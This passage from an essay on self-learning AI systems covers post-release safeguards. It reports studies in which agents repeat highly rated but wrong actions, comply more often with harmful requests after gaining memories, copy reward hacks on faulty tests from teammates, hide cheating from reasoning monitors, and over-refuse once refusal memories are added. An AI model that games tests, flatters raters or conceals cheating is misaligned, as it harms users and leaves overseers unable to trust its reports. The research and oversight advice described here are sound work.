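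They also tested whether agents would repeat actions that had pleased past users. In 40 invented cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, the agent saw records of earlier actions and the ratings they had received. More than 60% of the time, leading models chose an action that had earned good ratings but was wrong for the new case. They never did so without the records. In one case, a medical agent whose records showed high ratings for reassurance told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply.

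Bad habits of this kind can appear suddenly. In a simulation of 100 customer service conversations, an agent behaved steadily for the first 50 or so. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began giving refunds far too freely. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually in models that retrained their own weights. A monthly check may catch a gradual decline early, but an agent acting on a bad memory can do a lot of damage between two checks.

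Later work found the same problem in newer models, with one exception. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested 11 models on 40 such cases. The table shows the share of unsafe responses from four of these models, without and with the stored records.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
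| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% → 90% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 20% |
| Grok 4 | 40% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 10% → 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Each field has about ten cases, so small differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in a different test, which shows that a model can pass a test for one kind of bad lesson and still learn another. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The memories contained many examples of finishing a task and none of declining one. Replacing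 them with neutral text of the same length kept the rates close to their starting levels. None of the models recovered with further experience. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they then refused harmless requests too.

Simple warnings help only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers. After three rounds, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe advice in 83.1% of cases. Safety instructions reduced this to 53.7%, and adding a tool for correcting false memories reduced it to 26.9%. But on tasks that required the agent to use software, the two measures together lowered the rate only from 90.4% to 81.7%.

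All of these agents had experience that should have improved their work, and in some cases it probably did. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against treating evidence of greater capability as evidence of safety. A clinic that measures only how many bookings its assistant completes would miss most of the changes described here.

### One lesson for every user

An update can give every copy of an AI system the same bad habit, while a medical resident's bad habit stays with one doctor. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the update that made it flatter users, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

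A doctor's bad habit is also easier to spot than an AI system's, because colleagues who trained elsewhere do things differently. If every copy of an AI system changes on the same day, there may be nothing left to compare it with. A clinic can keep a basis for comparison by leaving some cases with the previous version or with human staff.

Corrections spread between copies of a system as quickly as errors do. Developers can benefit from this safely by letting one copy learn first and passing its lessons to the others only after somebody has checked them.

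### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can pass on bad habits without any update from the developer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

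In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, which the software had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat didn't stop all later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated anyway. They could see from the file which code passed the faulty test. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the software hadn't yet labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it.

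Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six others, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2% of the time.

It is less clear how long the habit lasts. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on 70% of new problems later in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents who hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used a single model, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

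Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw the cheat accepted. But a clinic shouldn't choose a model by its maker, because another Claude model did copy a cheat. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to trick the software that ran their tests, then showed the resulting code to stronger models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one of the tricks in 52% to 85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. In some chains of agents, the trick continued after the agent that introduced it had left, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive. Having an agent review the code reduced the cheating, though separate reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

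These results suggest keeping failed work out of any file that other agents read, or storing it only with the correct solution. Vaid points out that nobody has yet shown that removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading, but the precaution takes little effort. Human supervisors still need the full record, so they should keep their error log where the agents can't use it as a source of examples.

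### How many errors people record

Hospitals have long asked staff to report errors, but many still go unreported. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* (Kurihara, Watari and colleagues, 2022) covered 5,810 residents. In the previous year, 76.5% had come across at least one incident that harmed or could have harmed a patient, but only 46.9% had filed a report. Of the 4,449 residents who had come across an incident, 1,842, or 41%, had reported nothing. These figures rely on the residents' memories, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

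When asked about obstacles to reporting incidents, 45% of respondents mentioned the time it takes, 32% said they didn't know which incidents to report, and only 6% feared punishment. Promising not to blame anyone is therefore unlikely to be enough. The form also has to be short, and the criteria for what to report have to be clear.

Medical records leave out many errors. AHRQ PSNet's *Beyond the medical record* (2011) summarises interviews with 26 American medical residents about 73 errors. Fewer than half of the errors appeared in the patient's record, and the residents had discussed another third without writing them down.

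Software can log every action, but it can't label an action as an error without some signal that the result was wrong. So the log should also draw on corrections by staff, complaints, takeovers and a random sample of cases that seemed to go well. For each error, it should record the version of the system, the stored notes the system used, whether it was running a trial, what happened and what could have happened. Without the version and the notes, engineers may never find out where the system learned to make the error.

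### A review without blame

In a morbidity and mortality conference, doctors review cases in which a patient died or had a complication and try to work out why. Software companies hold similar reviews, called post-mortems, after a service fails. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account of the flattering update to a good post-mortem. A review is blameless if nobody is punished for an honest account. People who hide an error can still face consequences, and the company still owes compensation to anyone it harmed.

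Medical culture often falls short of this. Malling, Skipper and colleagues (2025), in *Residents' perspectives on their training in managing errors in health care*, spoke to 22 Danish residents, who described a "zero-fault culture" in which doctors mostly talked about errors in private. The residents found it very instructive when a workplace discussed errors at regular meetings. Several complained that they seldom heard what happened after a report. The group was small and from one country, but this complaint fits the Japanese survey, in which people who had filed reports were more likely than others to complain about a lack of feedback.

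Suppose a clinic's AI assistant has started offering urgent patients a convenient appointment next week when one was available today. Reviewers should find out when this began, what the assistant had just learned and why that lesson looked like a success. The log might show that a patient gave a high rating after getting their preferred time, and that the assistant then stored a note to offer preferred times first. Deleting the note would stop the immediate problem. But if patients' ratings remain the only measure of success, the assistant will probably learn the same thing again, so the clinic also has to change the scoring.

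The people at the review need protection from blame more than the assistant does. A receptionist who approved the bookings or an engineer who chose the ratings may know exactly what went wrong.

AI systems still have a version of the problem. Vaid cites an experiment in which researchers used a program to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the model when the reasoning revealed cheating. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it. Engineers should therefore be very careful about lowering a system's score because of its own admissions, since it may stop admitting errors but continue to make them. Even without such penalties, a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal cheating. Hu and colleagues found that two of their trained models hid or disguised nearly all their cheats, and two others about 30%.

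### Testing the next version

Every error in the log should become a test for later versions. If the assistant gave an urgent patient a late appointment, engineers can write 50 variations of the case with different symptoms, ages and wording, and require each new version of the assistant to pass them. They should keep some variations out of training, because the system may otherwise memorize the answers without learning the rule.

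A collection like this catches known errors when they return but can't catch a new one the first time it appears, which is how flattery got through at OpenAI. After the withdrawal, the company added tests for flattery and decided that behaviour problems could block a release even when other results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers who feel that something is wrong.

Frequent updates need much more reliable tests than occasional ones. A company that releases an update every five hours makes about 1,750 releases a year. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such release in a year is about 83%. With four releases a year, the chance is 0.4%.

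Small losses can also add up. An update that makes a system 0.1 percentage points less likely to refuse a harmful request would pass almost any comparison with the previous version. After 100 such updates, which would take three weeks at Cursor's pace, the system would be 10 points less likely to refuse. Engineers should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the version supervisors last approved.

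### Releasing it to a few people first

A version that passes the tests should go to a small share of users before everyone gets it. How long this stage should last depends on what the developer wants to detect. Suppose the current version makes a certain error in 1% of cases and the new one in 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 2,300 cases with each version. A service that handles a million cases a day and gives the new version 1% of them will have enough in under six hours. A clinic with 100 cases a day, split evenly between the versions, will need about six weeks.

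Small clinics would do better to pool their results, or to let the developer finish this stage elsewhere and then compensate the places that went first. Even a large service shouldn't hurry if the harm takes time to appear. It can find broken commands in six hours, but that is hardly enough time to learn whether a chatbot has encouraged somebody to quit their job.

### Going back to an earlier version

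If a harmful lesson gets through, the developer needs to roll the system back to an earlier version. OpenAI could do this within about a day because it still had the old model. For a system that learns through memory, engineers need dated copies of the notes and a record of which notes came from which cases. If the assistant wrote ten more notes while following a false one, deleting the false one leaves the other ten in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* lists records for rollback among the things that aren't yet routine.

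A rollback also removes good lessons learned since the earlier version, which can make people reluctant to use it. Saving copies more frequently reduces the loss. Supervisors should decide beforehand what result triggers a rollback, as they do for a return to closer supervision. They should also practise the rollback before they need it, because the old version might no longer work if the clinic has replaced its calendar software.

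Engineers also have to deal with the records from the bad period, because if they restore the old version and train it on the same conversations with the same scores, it may well learn the same lesson. A rollback doesn't undo what the system did to people, so someone has to go through the log, find the patients with late appointments and call them.

### Rules for approved systems that change

Regulators usually approve a product as it is when they examine it, but a product that learns can change afterwards. In the United States, the FDA addresses this problem for medical devices with predetermined change control plans. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of such a plan: the changes the maker intends to make, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. A company whose software reads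 chest scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it still finds at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance consists of recommendations, but once the agency has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it to avoid a new application. Brown and Szewczyk note that some changes still require a new application.

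Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning after release. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs become part of what it learns from later. For example, a system that screens job applicants might wrongly reject people from one school. The employer never hires them, so no record shows that they would have done well, and the system keeps rejecting them. Developers must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and deal with any that remain.

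Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the developer determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so the effect is similar to that of an American change plan.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, which took effect on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes the rule on feedback loops in section 2. The rule on planned changes is in section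 5, so it isn't delayed, but it has little practical effect before the new dates because the developer's duty to have a system assessed is in section 3.

The American and European approaches both suit systems that engineers tune and test between releases. When a system learns on the job, its developer can't list in advance what it will learn, but can still specify what may change, which tests every version must pass and what triggers a rollback. A regulator could approve those limits instead of the individual lessons.

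Neither set of rules would have done much about Composer's broken commands or ChatGPT's flattery, since a coding assistant and a general chatbot aren't normally medical devices or high-risk systems under these provisions. Customers can ask for similar protection in their contracts. A hospital could require notice of every update, the new version's results on cases where the system has failed there before, and the right to stay on the old version until its staff have reviewed those results.
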